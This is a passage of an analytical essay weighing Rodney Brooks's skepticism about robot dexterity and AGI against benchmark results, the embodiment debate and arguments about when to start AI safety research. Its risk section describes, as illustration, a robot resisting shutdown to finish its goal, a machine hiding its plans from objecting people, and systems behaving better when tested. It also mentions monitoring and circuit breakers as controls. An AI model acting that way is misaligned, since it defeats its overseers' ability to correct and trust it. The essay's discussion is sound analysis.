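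Some sensors imitate skin more closely by using a small camera inside a soft rubber fingertip to film the rubber from behind. When the finger presses on a coin, the coin's outline appears in the rubber. A VLA can process the resulting picture much like any other, and the sensor works in the dark. Meta is among the companies developing such fingertips. But Holson told Scientific American that touch sensors are still far behind cameras, and that they are more expensive and more delicate.

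Brooks thinks developers need to collect touch data on a large scale. Most of the very large collections so far hold other kinds of data. Tinelli, in *Robots That Work*, mentions 100,000 hours of first-person video of factory workers that a company called Build AI released in 2025, which contains no touch data. Brooks would be wrong about the data if robots trained mainly on such video learned to find and turn a key by feel. If they improved only after developers added touch sensors, he would be right about the data but might still be wrong about how long it would take.

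### Robots at work

In February 2026 Physical Intelligence reported on two trials with partner companies. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) says that a laundry robot from Weave Robotics ran without human control 92% of the time at a cleaner's, and that another partner's robot packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse. When the warehouse robots had trouble, people stepped in, and the company used their corrections as training data.

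At 92% autonomy, a person has to help for about 38 minutes of an eight-hour shift. One person could therefore look after 12 robots at most, and fewer in practice because two robots will sometimes need help at the same time. That could already save a lot of labor. But a household with one robot would need someone on call, and Brooks noted in January that all current plans for home robots involved remote operators.

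Brooks also wrote that month that humanoid robots "have not demonstrated any practical work", which was too strong. Figure had reported in November 2025 that its robots had spent more than 1,250 hours at a BMW factory in South Carolina and had loaded over 90,000 sheet-metal parts, about 72 an hour. Agility Robotics said the same month that its humanoid, Digit, had moved more than 100,000 plastic totes in a warehouse in Georgia. These figures come from the makers, but the robots were doing real work for customers. Neither job needs much dexterity, so neither counts against his forecast about hands.

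These deployments were also small by the standards of industrial robotics. According to Brooks, one of Rethink's Sawyer robots ran for 35,236 hours in an Oregon factory before it shut down in late 2025. That equals four years of continuous operation and is 28 times what Figure reported for its whole project at BMW. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024 and about 4.7 million in use. Most repeat a programmed job, and they still do nearly all the paid work that robots do in factories.

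Several people in the industry are more cautious than its advertising. Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, told the Wall Street Journal, in remarks Brooks quotes, that his company was still trying to make a humanoid "that does useful work". Kaan Dogrusoz, the head of Weave, compared today's humanoids to Apple's Newton, a hand-held computer of the 1990s that failed because the technology wasn't ready. He said this about two months before the report on his own company's laundry robot. FedEx was still testing humanoids for loading trucks in early 2026, and the head of Boston Dynamics expected robots to enter homes in five to ten years. Holson has shortened his own estimate for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six.

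Other company heads still promise much more. Brooks cites one who expects humanoid robots in 10% of American homes by 2030. That would mean going from almost none to about 13 million in four years, and Brooks knows of no technology that has spread so fast. His skepticism about this forecast seems likely to prove right.

### Legs, races and hammers

Humanoid robots have improved much faster at running than at handling things. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, one ran 100 meters nearly two-tenths of a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. Semafor's *Chinese humanoid robot beats Bolt's time* (2026) says this was more than ten seconds faster than the previous year's best robot. Open's *The Robot Olympics* (2026) reports that the number of robots grew from about 500 to more than 2,000, and that far more of them ran without remote control.

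The same robots did poorly at practical tasks. Nature's *'Robot Olympics' reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026) notes that they struggled to hammer nails, a chore from Holson's second set. Notebookcheck's *Humanoids flop in first real firefighting drill* (2026) reports that human firefighters did far better than the humanoids in a drill before the games. Moravec's paradox roughly predicts the robots' trouble with their hands, but not their success at running, which is an even older skill than using tools. A flat track makes running much easier, since nothing on it moves unexpectedly and the robot touches only the ground.

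Brooks's warning that walking robots are dangerous has held up well. The sprinter had trouble braking and crashed into a padded wall. Industrial robots have a red button that cuts power to the motors, but if someone presses it on a walking robot, the robot may fall on them. Rethink gave its robots a circuit that used the motors as brakes when the power went off, so an arm came down slowly. Brooks thinks someone may find a similar solution for legs, but nobody has yet. Some makers build lighter humanoids, which are safer to stand near but too weak to help an elderly person out of bed.

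Others have replaced the legs with wheels, as Brooks predicted. The Chinese company Unitree now sells a humanoid upper body on a wheeled base. Tinelli says it runs for six hours on a charge, three times as long as the walking version. Holson also prefers wheels for safety. Unitree's chief executive, whose company profits from the enthusiasm for humanoids, has suggested that the industry is a decade away from its equivalent of ChatGPT.

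### What would refute the 2036 forecast

Brooks's forecast allows for more progress than the word "pathetic" suggests. In January 2026 he wrote that the dexterity of robots in use might "improve markedly" within ten years and still be pathetic compared with a person's, so a robot that folds laundry all day in a shop would not prove him wrong. In the dexterity essay, however, he went further and called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect robots that can replace people at manual work "any time within decades". The evidence since then gives more reason to doubt the essay's claim than the forecast for 2036, because the essay's claim rules out success over a much longer period.

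Winning one of Holson's medals can't refute either claim, because a robot can win with a single success at a tenth of human speed. Employers need to know how often a robot fails. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time has only about a 5% chance of doing 300 jobs in a row without a mistake, so after watching 300 straight successes, an employer can be fairly confident that the success rate is at least 99%. But one success in a video is consistent with failing half the time, as Physical Intelligence's robots did.

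A robot would convincingly refute Brooks's forecast if it went on sale before 2036 and worked at about human speed, with no remote operator, in homes or workplaces its makers had never seen. It should be able to button a shirt, find a particular key at the bottom of a bag by feel, and pick up and use an unfamiliar tool. An independent tester would have to choose the objects and count every failure, including any objects dropped or broken. Failure at just one of these tasks would not vindicate Brooks, since people with good hands also fumble with buttons, but his forecast would be right if most of the tasks were still beyond every robot on sale.

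No robot was close to that standard in late 2026. But Brooks's forecast has nine years left, and Holson, who knew the field well, had overestimated by more than a year how long robots would take to do chores that they did within three months. Brooks's prediction that homes will not soon fill with humanoids is well supported, but his prediction about hands is much less certain than when he made it.

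## Whether general intelligence needs a body

Evidence about robot hands counts against early AGI only if AGI needs a body. People who think it does may mean any of three things:

- A machine can't learn ordinary concepts, such as "heavy" or "inside", without a body.
- A machine without a body might use such words correctly but can't understand them.
- A machine needs a body to do physical work.

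Nobody disputes that a machine needs a body to do physical work. If it also needed one to learn concepts, slow progress in robotics could delay every kind of AGI. The claim that understanding requires a body matters mainly to people who think an AGI must have a mind like ours.

### Turing's two routes

In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report that was unpublished until 1970, Turing discussed whether to give a thinking machine a body. Brooks says in *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence* that this report mattered more to him than Turing's famous 1950 paper. Turing thought the "sure" way to make a thinking machine was to take a whole person and replace every part with machinery, such as television cameras, microphones and wheels. A very large computer would control the robot remotely. The robot would have to roam the countryside to find things out for itself. Turing thought this would seriously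 endanger ordinary citizens, and that the robot would still have no experience of food, sex or sport.

Turing set this plan aside as too slow and impractical. He proposed to find out what a "brain" with almost no body could do in five fields: games, learning languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. He had doubts about language learning because it seemed to depend too much on sense organs and movement.

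LLMs have shown that a machine can become fluent in language without a body. Brooks concedes that they did so with "none of the long expected grounding in experience in the real world". Turing believed that people learn mostly from other people, a process he called cultural search. Brooks took this as a reason to build robots that learn by interacting with people. LLMs instead learned from what people had written, so a machine can learn a good deal from human culture without such interaction.

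### Being situated and being embodied

Since 1991 Brooks has distinguished between being situated and being embodied, which people often treat as the same thing. A situated machine responds to what is happening around it now, not to an abstract description of the world. An embodied machine has a body, and its actions immediately affect what it senses.

Brooks gives an example of each combination. A program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers is neither situated nor embodied. A robot that moves its limbs to stop itself spinning after someone throws it into the air is embodied but not situated. A robot face that holds a conversation is situated but not really embodied, since it doesn't physically interact with its surroundings. His company's warehouse cart is both, because it avoids people and responds to a light push on its handle. He thinks current training methods leave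 out robots' forces and inertia, which turns the robots into "just apps with legs and arms".

By these definitions, a chatbot that answers a question from text alone is neither situated nor embodied. An AI agent that operates a live website is arguably situated, because what is on the screen determines its next click and the click changes the screen, but it is not embodied, because it feels no physical forces. Some of the evidence that intelligence needs a body may therefore show only that a learner needs to act and see what happens.

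### Mitchell's four fallacies

Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, blamed overconfident forecasts on four mistaken assumptions. Both Brooks and Hofstadter commented on a draft. The assumptions are:

1. **Success at a narrow task is a step toward general intelligence.** She quotes Stuart Dreyfus, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward the moon.
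2. **What is easy for people is easy for machines.** Moravec's paradox is her counterexample.
3. **Words such as "read" and "understand" mean the same thing for a machine as for a person.** A machine can beat people on a test with "reading comprehension" in its name and still read much less well than they do.
4. **Intelligence is all in the brain.** Mitchell thinks it also depends on the body, and probably on emotions and social life.

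Her evidence for the importance of the body comes from several sciences. The brain systems for thinking are closely linked to those for sensing and moving. Abstract concepts also seem to draw on bodily experience, as when people say that prices rise or that they grasp an idea. She compared neural networks to a brain in a vat, which takes in data but never acts on the world.

This is good evidence about people, but it doesn't show that a machine has to acquire concepts the same way. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a report on a workshop where Mitchell spoke, gives a more modest version of her point, that it is hard to understand intelligence without considering the body and its surroundings. That may be true, but engineers have built LLMs without understanding intelligence very well.

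Mitchell began with three technologies that had proved much harder than people expected: self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions. ChatGPT came out the following year, so the first of the three to arrive was the one that doesn't need a body. By late 2026 driverless taxis were running in a few cities, and housekeeping robots were still mostly in trials.

### LeCun's case for video

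Yann LeCun argues that LLMs won't reach human-level intelligence because text contains too little information about the physical world. He argues that AI should learn a world model from video. A world model predicts what will happen next, including the results of the system's own actions.

He has supported this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If about 2 million nerve fibers from the eyes each carry 10 bytes a second, the child has received

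16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 10 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes.

A large LLM of 2024 was trained on about 10¹³ tokens, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes at two bytes per token. The child has taken in more than 50 times as much data through its eyes alone.

Counting bytes exaggerates the difference, because each moment of vision is nearly the same as the one before. LeCun replies that this repetition is useful, since it gives a system something to predict. But children blind from birth receive none of this data and still learn to talk and reason. Their example shows that intelligence doesn't need vision, but they do have touch, hearing and movement, so it leaves open whether intelligence needs a body.

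LeCun has also underestimated what text contains. In 2022 he said that no LLM, however large, would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots were answering correctly when asked what happens to the object.

LeCun's approach seems useful for robots. In 2025 his group at Meta trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could control robot arms that picked up and moved objects in laboratories that weren't in its training data. But a system learning from video isn't acting on anything or feeling any forces. LeCun is therefore arguing that AI needs better data about the world, which is different from arguing that it needs a body.

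Brooks thinks it is reasonable to want world models but complains that people define the term however suits them. He calls it "wacky" to spend tens of millions of dollars learning a world model from video games, because a game's source code already contains its world model.

### What ARC-AGI measures

If a machine needed a body to learn basic concepts, a system without one should do badly in an unfamiliar world that requires those concepts. The ARC-AGI tests come close to checking this prediction. Chollet introduced them in 2019 and later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs them.

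Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has harder puzzles of the same kind, which take people about five minutes each.

For years, training larger language models on more text hardly raised their scores on ARC-AGI-1. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), even the language models of March 2026 did poorly on that test if they had to answer without reasoning first. Scores rose sharply in late 2024, when OpenAI tested models trained to reason at length before answering. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) concluded that progress required more than scaling up the older methods. OpenAI's models made that progress by adding reasoning, without having a body.

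Scores on these two tests probably overstate how well models learn new things. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, and train on the solutions. The foundation suspects this has happened, whether deliberately or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the number code that ARC-AGI assigns to colors, although nobody had told it the code.

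ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has a few controls, but isn't told what they do or what the goal is, and has to find out by experimenting. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people, so random trial and error scores badly. The games use only very basic concepts of the kind a body is supposed to teach: objects persist, shapes have an inside and an outside, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals.

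In Brooks's terms, the player is arguably situated in the game but has no body. The designers made the games turn-based to test reasoning rather than reflexes.

### From under 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, people could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the new model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

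The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. With the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from earlier turns and condenses the record when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already argued for these two features using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

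Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, which Sol used, Astra scored 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW made this mistake too.

The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because a person also remembers what they were thinking a few moves ago. Neither harness explains how to play, so the gap between the two scores suggests that Astra's main weakness in these games was choosing what to write down rather than working out how the games behaved.

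With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after AI could finish the games, but people lost that advantage within six months. Astra also invented a shorthand for recording where objects were, what the rules seemed to be and which moves to make next. This shorthand is a small world model, although LeCun considers this kind of system a dead end.

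### FrontierMath

George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez argued in 2000 that people build even advanced mathematics from bodily metaphors, such as thinking of numbers as points along a path. If mathematicians need a body to acquire those metaphors, a machine without one should struggle with research-level problems.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath tests this with difficult problems, most of them private, whose answers a computer can check. When Epoch added Tier 4, the hardest level, in July 2025, the best score on its 50 problems was about 5%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

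The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version of FrontierMath with 43 Tier 4 problems, after finding errors in 42% of all its problems. The corrections probably raised scores, but they can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a perfect solver would have scored 58%, well above 5%.

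The table shows the changes on all these tests. The latest ARC-AGI scores are for GPT-6.2 Astra and come from ARC Prize figures that Zvi quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The earlier scores on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 come from contests that limited how much computing power each entry could use, so those two rows exaggerate the improvement.

| Test | Early score | Latest score |
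|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | About 20%, 2020 contest | 98.5%, November 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24%, 2025 contest | 95.8%, November 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | Below 1%, March 2026 | 70.3%, November 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | 99.9%, September 2026 | 100%, November 2026 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% of 50 problems, July 2025 | 97.6% of 43 problems, September 2026 |

Someone who thinks intelligence needs a body can reply that language models rely on people's bodily experience, because they learned from text that people wrote. That is probably true. But if a machine can learn concepts secondhand, it doesn't need a body of its own to do so.

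The claim that a machine without a body can't understand its concepts is harder to settle. If it means that such a machine will make mistakes a person wouldn't, researchers can test for those mistakes. If it means that the machine wouldn't understand anything however well it performed, the claim has no bearing on when machines will be able to do a person's work.

### What the scores leave out

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is much more open-ended. Mike Knoop, the foundation's other co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW.

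Marcus also denies that Astra is AGI. He has argued for years that neural networks do well on problems close to their training data but become unreliable further away. He wants developers to combine them with programs that reason using explicit symbols. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don’t Tell the Whole Story* quotes a definition of AGI based entirely on reliability, "the point where you can trust the output without checking".

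No current system meets that standard. Zvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what its user wanted. Every, a company that tests new models on its own work, reported that none of the staff who tried Astra switched back to it, and that it stopped too soon when building complete programs. SemiAnalysis gave it 37.6% for alignment on the GDPx benchmark, up from a previous best of 9.3%, partly for asking permission before acting and not leaking personal data. Some of the people Zvi quotes were delighted with it, especially those using it for mathematics.

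These failures support Marcus's argument, but they are weak evidence that AI needs a body. Every's testers preferred other models, which don't have bodies either, so at least part of the problem must come from how OpenAI trained this one. Marcus's remedy doesn't involve a body, and he could be right about reliability even if Brooks is wrong about robots.

### Could AI without a body solve robotics?

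An AI that works only on a computer could still do much of the research needed to build better robots. It could write control software, choose training methods, design hands and sensors, and test its ideas in simulation. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes demonstrations in which GPT-6 Astra wrote code for three-dimensional designs and laid out circuit boards.

Zvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41% on the robotics benchmark Ember-0, where the previous best was 20%. He concludes that robotics is quickly becoming another example of the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's claim that general methods with more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. One benchmark score is weak evidence for that, particularly when it is still below 50%.

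Brooks thinks machine learning won't produce a robot that can safely help an elderly person out of bed, because the unsolved problems lie in design, materials and engineering. This is a good objection to companies that expect more data to solve everything. It is weaker against an AI that can do engineering, since that AI could work on the materials and design too.

Some of the work would still have to happen in the physical world. Simulators are good at rigid objects moving freely but much worse at friction, cloth and peanut butter, so somebody has to measure how real materials behave. Somebody also has to build the prototypes, record what touch sensors detect, and check that the robot is safe around people. An AI could do this without a body of its own by directing technicians or controlling laboratory robots, but it would have to wait for the results.

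Some trials are easy to speed up by using more robots. Suppose a company wants to be 95% confident that its robot fails at a two-minute task no more than once in 10,000 attempts. The company needs about 30,000 attempts without a failure, which would take one robot 1,000 hours. Ten robots working day and night could finish in a little over four days.

Wear is harder to test quickly. A hundred robot hands running for two weeks add up to almost four years of use, but each hand has only two weeks of wear. Engineers can wear parts out faster with heavier loads, but then they have to judge whether the results apply to normal use. AI could therefore greatly shorten the time between trials without shortening every trial.

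### Which definitions the robotics argument reaches

| What an AGI must be able to do | Does slow progress in robotics make it less likely soon? |
|---|---|
| Intellectual work at a computer | No |
| AI research without human help | No |
| Most economically valuable work | Only if manual work makes up enough of the total |
| All economically valuable work | Yes |
| Learn "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can" (ARC Prize) | Yes, if this includes manual skills, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test |
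| Think and understand as a person does | Only if understanding requires a body |

Even if general intelligence needs a body, the sixty-year history of robot hands is a poor guide to when it will arrive. People did nearly all of that research, most of it with far less computing power than researchers have now. If an AI that can do most intellectual work comes first, it could do much of the remaining research on hands. The delay would then depend largely on how long physical trials took and how fast factories could build the robots.

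## What the skeptical arguments imply for AI risk

A forecast that AGI is far off doesn't by itself show that its dangers need little attention now, though many people who accept the forecast draw that conclusion. The conclusion also depends on two assumptions that could both be false even if the forecast is right: that nothing short of AGI could do very serious harm, and that people will still have time to prepare once AGI is closer.

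### Brooks's reassurance

In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), an essay he wrote for the Rethink Robotics website, Brooks told everyone to relax about malevolent machines. Several famous people who worked in technology, but not in AI, had recently warned about them. Brooks thought these people had mistaken real progress in finding patterns in data for progress toward a mind with purposes of its own.

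Software of that time could pick out videos with cats in them, but it didn't know that a cat is more like a dog than a salamander, and it didn't want anything. Brooks thought a machine could be malevolent only if it intended to do something and understood people's goals and motives. To succeed, it would also need to outwit people and have hands or other tools that worked better than theirs. He expected all this to take "most likely, centuries".

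Brooks's example was the Roomba, which he considered perhaps the most purposeful robot in the world. It cleans on a schedule, finds its way around rearranged furniture, and circles over a dirty patch until its sensors stop detecting dirt. But it treats a person like any other obstacle, and it doesn't know that houses exist. Brooks wrote that with spectacular luck, AI might have the intentions of a lizard within 30 years. The Robot Report's *Rodney Brooks AI systems very narrow tools* also quotes him as saying, "None of our AI systems have any intentionality."

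The essay is inconsistent about dates. Brooks cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts' predictions looked no different from other people's, and a large share put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Brooks concluded that the time scale is "a completely open question". But if it is, he had no basis for telling people not to worry for the next few hundred years.

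One commenter on *Rodney Brooks talks about Evil AI and mentions MIRI*, a LessWrong post about the essay, agreed with most of it and thought safety research was "probably mostly premature", but would not rule out a surprise breakthrough within 25 years. These opinions are compatible only if the breakthrough is very unlikely or the research would take much less than 25 years.

### Harm without malice

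Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, answers such reassurances in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He argues that a machine can be dangerous without malice if it is very competent and has the wrong goal. For example, a robot told to fetch coffee can't do so if it is switched off, so a capable enough robot has a reason to stop people from doing that, even though it doesn't fear death or dislike anyone.

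Brooks (2017) partly accepted this. After he buys a plane ticket, websites show him advertisements for flights to the same city, so software can pursue a badly chosen goal. But he rejected the thought experiment in which a machine told to make paper clips turns everything within reach into them. He argued that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society "without understanding the ways in which it was causing problems" for people.

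However, a machine could understand those problems without caring about them, just as a swindler knows what he is doing to his victims. If a machine's only goal is to make paper clips, knowing that people would object gives it a reason to hide its plans rather than drop them. Brooks's reply addresses the risk from a machine too stupid to notice the harm it does, but Russell is worried about a competent one.

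Brooks also called it a "vain hope" to look for mathematical proof that an AI system shares human goals. Large teams have worked for years without proving that a program of 1,000 lines is safe from hackers. He added that people have lived with horses for thousands of years and don't have a single theorem about them. He may well be right about proof, but this is a reason to look for other ways of making AI safe. Horses are a poor comparison, because they stayed much the same while people learned to handle them.

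### Whether milder machines would give a warning

Brooks's better argument is that people will see trouble coming. He wrote in 2017 that somewhat less intelligent and less belligerent machines will come before any that are intelligent and hostile enough to want to get rid of people. "Really grumpy machines" will come before those, annoying ones before that, and arrogant ones earlier still. He argued that people will have years of experience with them and will change both the machines and the world around them.

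The security expert Bruce Schneier quoted this passage with approval in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), and he too expected to see new security risks long before they arrived. Yet he had just signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He explained that he didn't expect extinction but thought AI deserved as much effort as future pandemics, a standard he called "a really low bar". So someone can agree with Brooks that warnings will come and still want work to start before they do.

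The warnings might also be less obvious than Brooks expects. Customers dislike grumpy and arrogant machines, so developers train their systems to be polite. That training removes the signs he told people to watch for, whether or not it removes their cause. A system that can tell when people are testing it may also behave better during the test than afterward.

Even clear warnings help only if people act on them. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) begins with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. Five of the eight groups of three students did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it only 10% of the time.

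Yudkowsky thinks the students were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm solves this problem because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels embarrassed about leaving. He argues that AGI will have no such alarm. Each advance will be like smoke under a door, and people will always be able to explain it away, as they did when they took Deep Blue's victory to show only that chess was easier than they had thought.

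Yudkowsky also doubts that experts can tell when a breakthrough is close. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he ran the first reactor to sustain one. Yudkowsky chose striking cases, and he admits that many people who said "fifty years" were right. He argues that the experts who were wrong felt the same as those who were right, because neither group could yet see how to do it. A confident prediction that AGI is centuries away is therefore weak evidence, but that doesn't mean AGI is near.

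At a conference, Yudkowsky questioned a panel of well-known researchers, most of whom thought AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI would not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He concluded that most people who confidently say AGI is distant aren't relying on any model of how the field will develop. Brooks is an exception, since he began publishing dated forecasts a few months later.

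Part of Yudkowsky's essay now looks too pessimistic. He predicted that people would be afraid of looking foolish if they called AGI imminent, and that this would last until it was too late. By 2023 the heads of leading AI companies had signed the same statement as Schneier, so worrying in public had become respectable. But Yudkowsky was right that people would keep disputing the evidence, as they have over whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI.

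### Hofstadter's doubts as a reason for calm

In a 2010 LessWrong discussion, someone asked whether anybody had asked Hofstadter why he wasn't doing everything he could to reduce the risks of AI. The answer was that he and the philosopher Daniel Dennett both seemed to think these issues were probably still far away. The evidence given was Hofstadter's 2007 interview with *American Scientist*, in which he said that human-level AI "doesn't seem on the horizon".

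This reported his forecast accurately but was a poor reason for calm, because a bad outcome is still bad if it is far away. In the interview, Hofstadter was explaining why he had left the singularity out of a book about what it means to be an "I". He said he was writing for people alive then, and that in 30 years his questions might no longer make sense. He wasn't saying that nobody should prepare, and he found the idea of the singularity disgusting.

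When Hofstadter changed his forecast in 2023, anyone who had relied on it since 2010 had lost 13 years in which to prepare.

### How long preparation takes

Russell compares AGI to a large asteroid due to hit the earth in about fifty years. Nobody would wait until the last year to start work, because the right time to start depends on both the date of impact and how long a solution will take to find. Yudkowsky credits him with a similar comparison to aliens due to land in thirty years.

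Both comparisons assume the danger is certain to come, which a skeptic doubts, but the argument also works if the probability is small. Suppose safety research takes 15 years and a skeptic gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within that time. If the research starts today, there is a 10% chance that AGI arrives first.

To find out what waiting would cost, the skeptic also needs a forecast for later years. The simplest assumption is that AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year if it hasn't arrived already, which here means about 0.7% a year. If people wait *w* years and the research then takes *n* years, the chance of being unprepared is

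1 − 0.9^((*w* + *n*)/15)

With a ten-year wait and 15 years of research, this gives 16.1%. The table varies the skeptic's forecast and the length of the research. Each cell gives the chance of being unprepared if research starts now, followed by the chance if it starts in ten years.

| Chance of AGI within 15 years | 5 years of research | 15 years of research | 30 years of research |
|---|---|---|---|
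| 1% | 0.3%, 1.0% | 1.0%, 1.7% | 2.0%, 2.6% |
| 10% | 3.5%, 10.0% | 10.0%, 16.1% | 19.0%, 24.5% |
| 30% | 11.2%, 30.0% | 30.0%, 44.8% | 51.0%, 61.4% |

For a skeptic whose forecast is 10%, waiting ten years adds about 6 percentage points to the risk, whether the research takes 5 years or 30. If the forecast is 1%, waiting adds less than 1 point. The added risk therefore depends much more on the forecast than on how long the research takes.

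Even if AGI is probably far off, there can be some risk in the near future. If the chance is the same every year, someone who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within 200 years should give it a 5% chance of arriving within 15. Brooks could reply that the chance is not constant because several discoveries must come first, in sequence. That would lower the risk in the next few years and strengthen his argument for waiting, but he would need to be confident about which discoveries are missing and how long each will take.

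Being unprepared doesn't always lead to disaster, and preparation costs money. Suppose that one unprepared arrival in ten ends in catastrophe, and that the research would prevent half of those catastrophes. In the middle case, waiting ten years then adds about 0.3 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, or 1 in 330. If ten years of research cost $10 billion, the money is well spent if the catastrophe would cost more than about $3.3 trillion, which is about 3% of the world's annual output. The alarm would probably still be false, since on these figures there is an 84% chance that no AGI arrives within 25 years.

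False alarms matter much more when the precaution is expensive. Suppose slowing AI down cost 1% of world output every year for ten years and reduced the risk of catastrophe by about a third of a percentage point. The slowdown would be worth it only if the catastrophe cost more than thirty years of world output. Human extinction would cost more than that, but most disasters would not. A skeptic can therefore consistently support research and oppose a slowdown.

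Waiting also has an advantage, because researchers will know more about the machines they have to make safe. Suppose only 40% of the work done in the next ten years is useful. Those ten years would produce four years' worth of useful research, and the full 15 years' worth would be finished after 21 years, compared with 25 if researchers waited. The chance of being unprepared would be 13.7% instead of 16.1%. Early research can therefore be worth doing even if most of it isn't useful, but if none of it were, waiting would be no worse and would cost less.

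LawAI, a legal research organization, applies similar reasoning to governments. It argues that AI has a real chance of being as disruptive as the industrial revolution within ten years, and that its future capabilities are deeply uncertain, so governments should build up their ability to respond to many different outcomes. This gets some of the benefit of waiting without postponing all preparation.

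The increasingly hostile machines that Brooks predicts would make it safe to delay safety research if they appeared early enough. If the research took 15 years and a reliable warning sign came 15 years before AGI, researchers could wait for the sign before starting. But if the sign came only five years before AGI, researchers who waited for it would be unprepared, no matter when AGI arrived. Brooks doesn't say how long the grumpy and belligerent stages would last, so his argument can't show that waiting is safe.

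### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan, the critic of Moravec's paradox, and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor have worked out the fullest policy for people who doubt that superintelligence is coming soon. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that organizations are slow to adopt AI, so it will change the world over decades, as electricity did. They don't dismiss its dangers. In a set of slides, Narayanan says of society's preparedness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track."

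Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's abilities to keep increasing indefinitely. In their view, the danger comes when a capable system also gains power, meaning the ability to change the world around it. Many safety researchers try to give powerful systems the right goals, but Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop systems from gaining that much power. Engineers already have ways to do this, such as limiting a program's access to what its task requires, monitoring what it does, and installing circuit breakers that shut it down when it crosses a limit.

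They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes a disaster by acting against the intentions of its makers or users, a "speculative" risk. By this they mean that the true risk could be zero, and that research might show whether it is. Their example is also an asteroid, YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032 until further measurements settled the question. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because observation now can't show whether it will happen.

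Waiting made sense for the asteroid because astronomers could easily measure its path and nothing they did was likely to change it. But nobody can settle the question about AI just by watching. It takes building tests, studying how models work inside and looking for deception, all of which is safety research. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this to some extent, since they want more funding for research on AI's risks.

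They would reject the calculation about preparation time. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from records of past crashes, but there have been no AGIs, and nobody has a reliable model of future ones. Estimates of AI risk are therefore personal judgments, and they often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the 10% as a measurement. But a government that decides to wait is also relying on an implicit judgment about how likely AGI is.

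Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions were wrong, instead of calculating expected costs. These include protecting whistleblowers, requiring companies to report accidents and building early-warning systems. Much of this would also suit someone who expects AGI in 2027.

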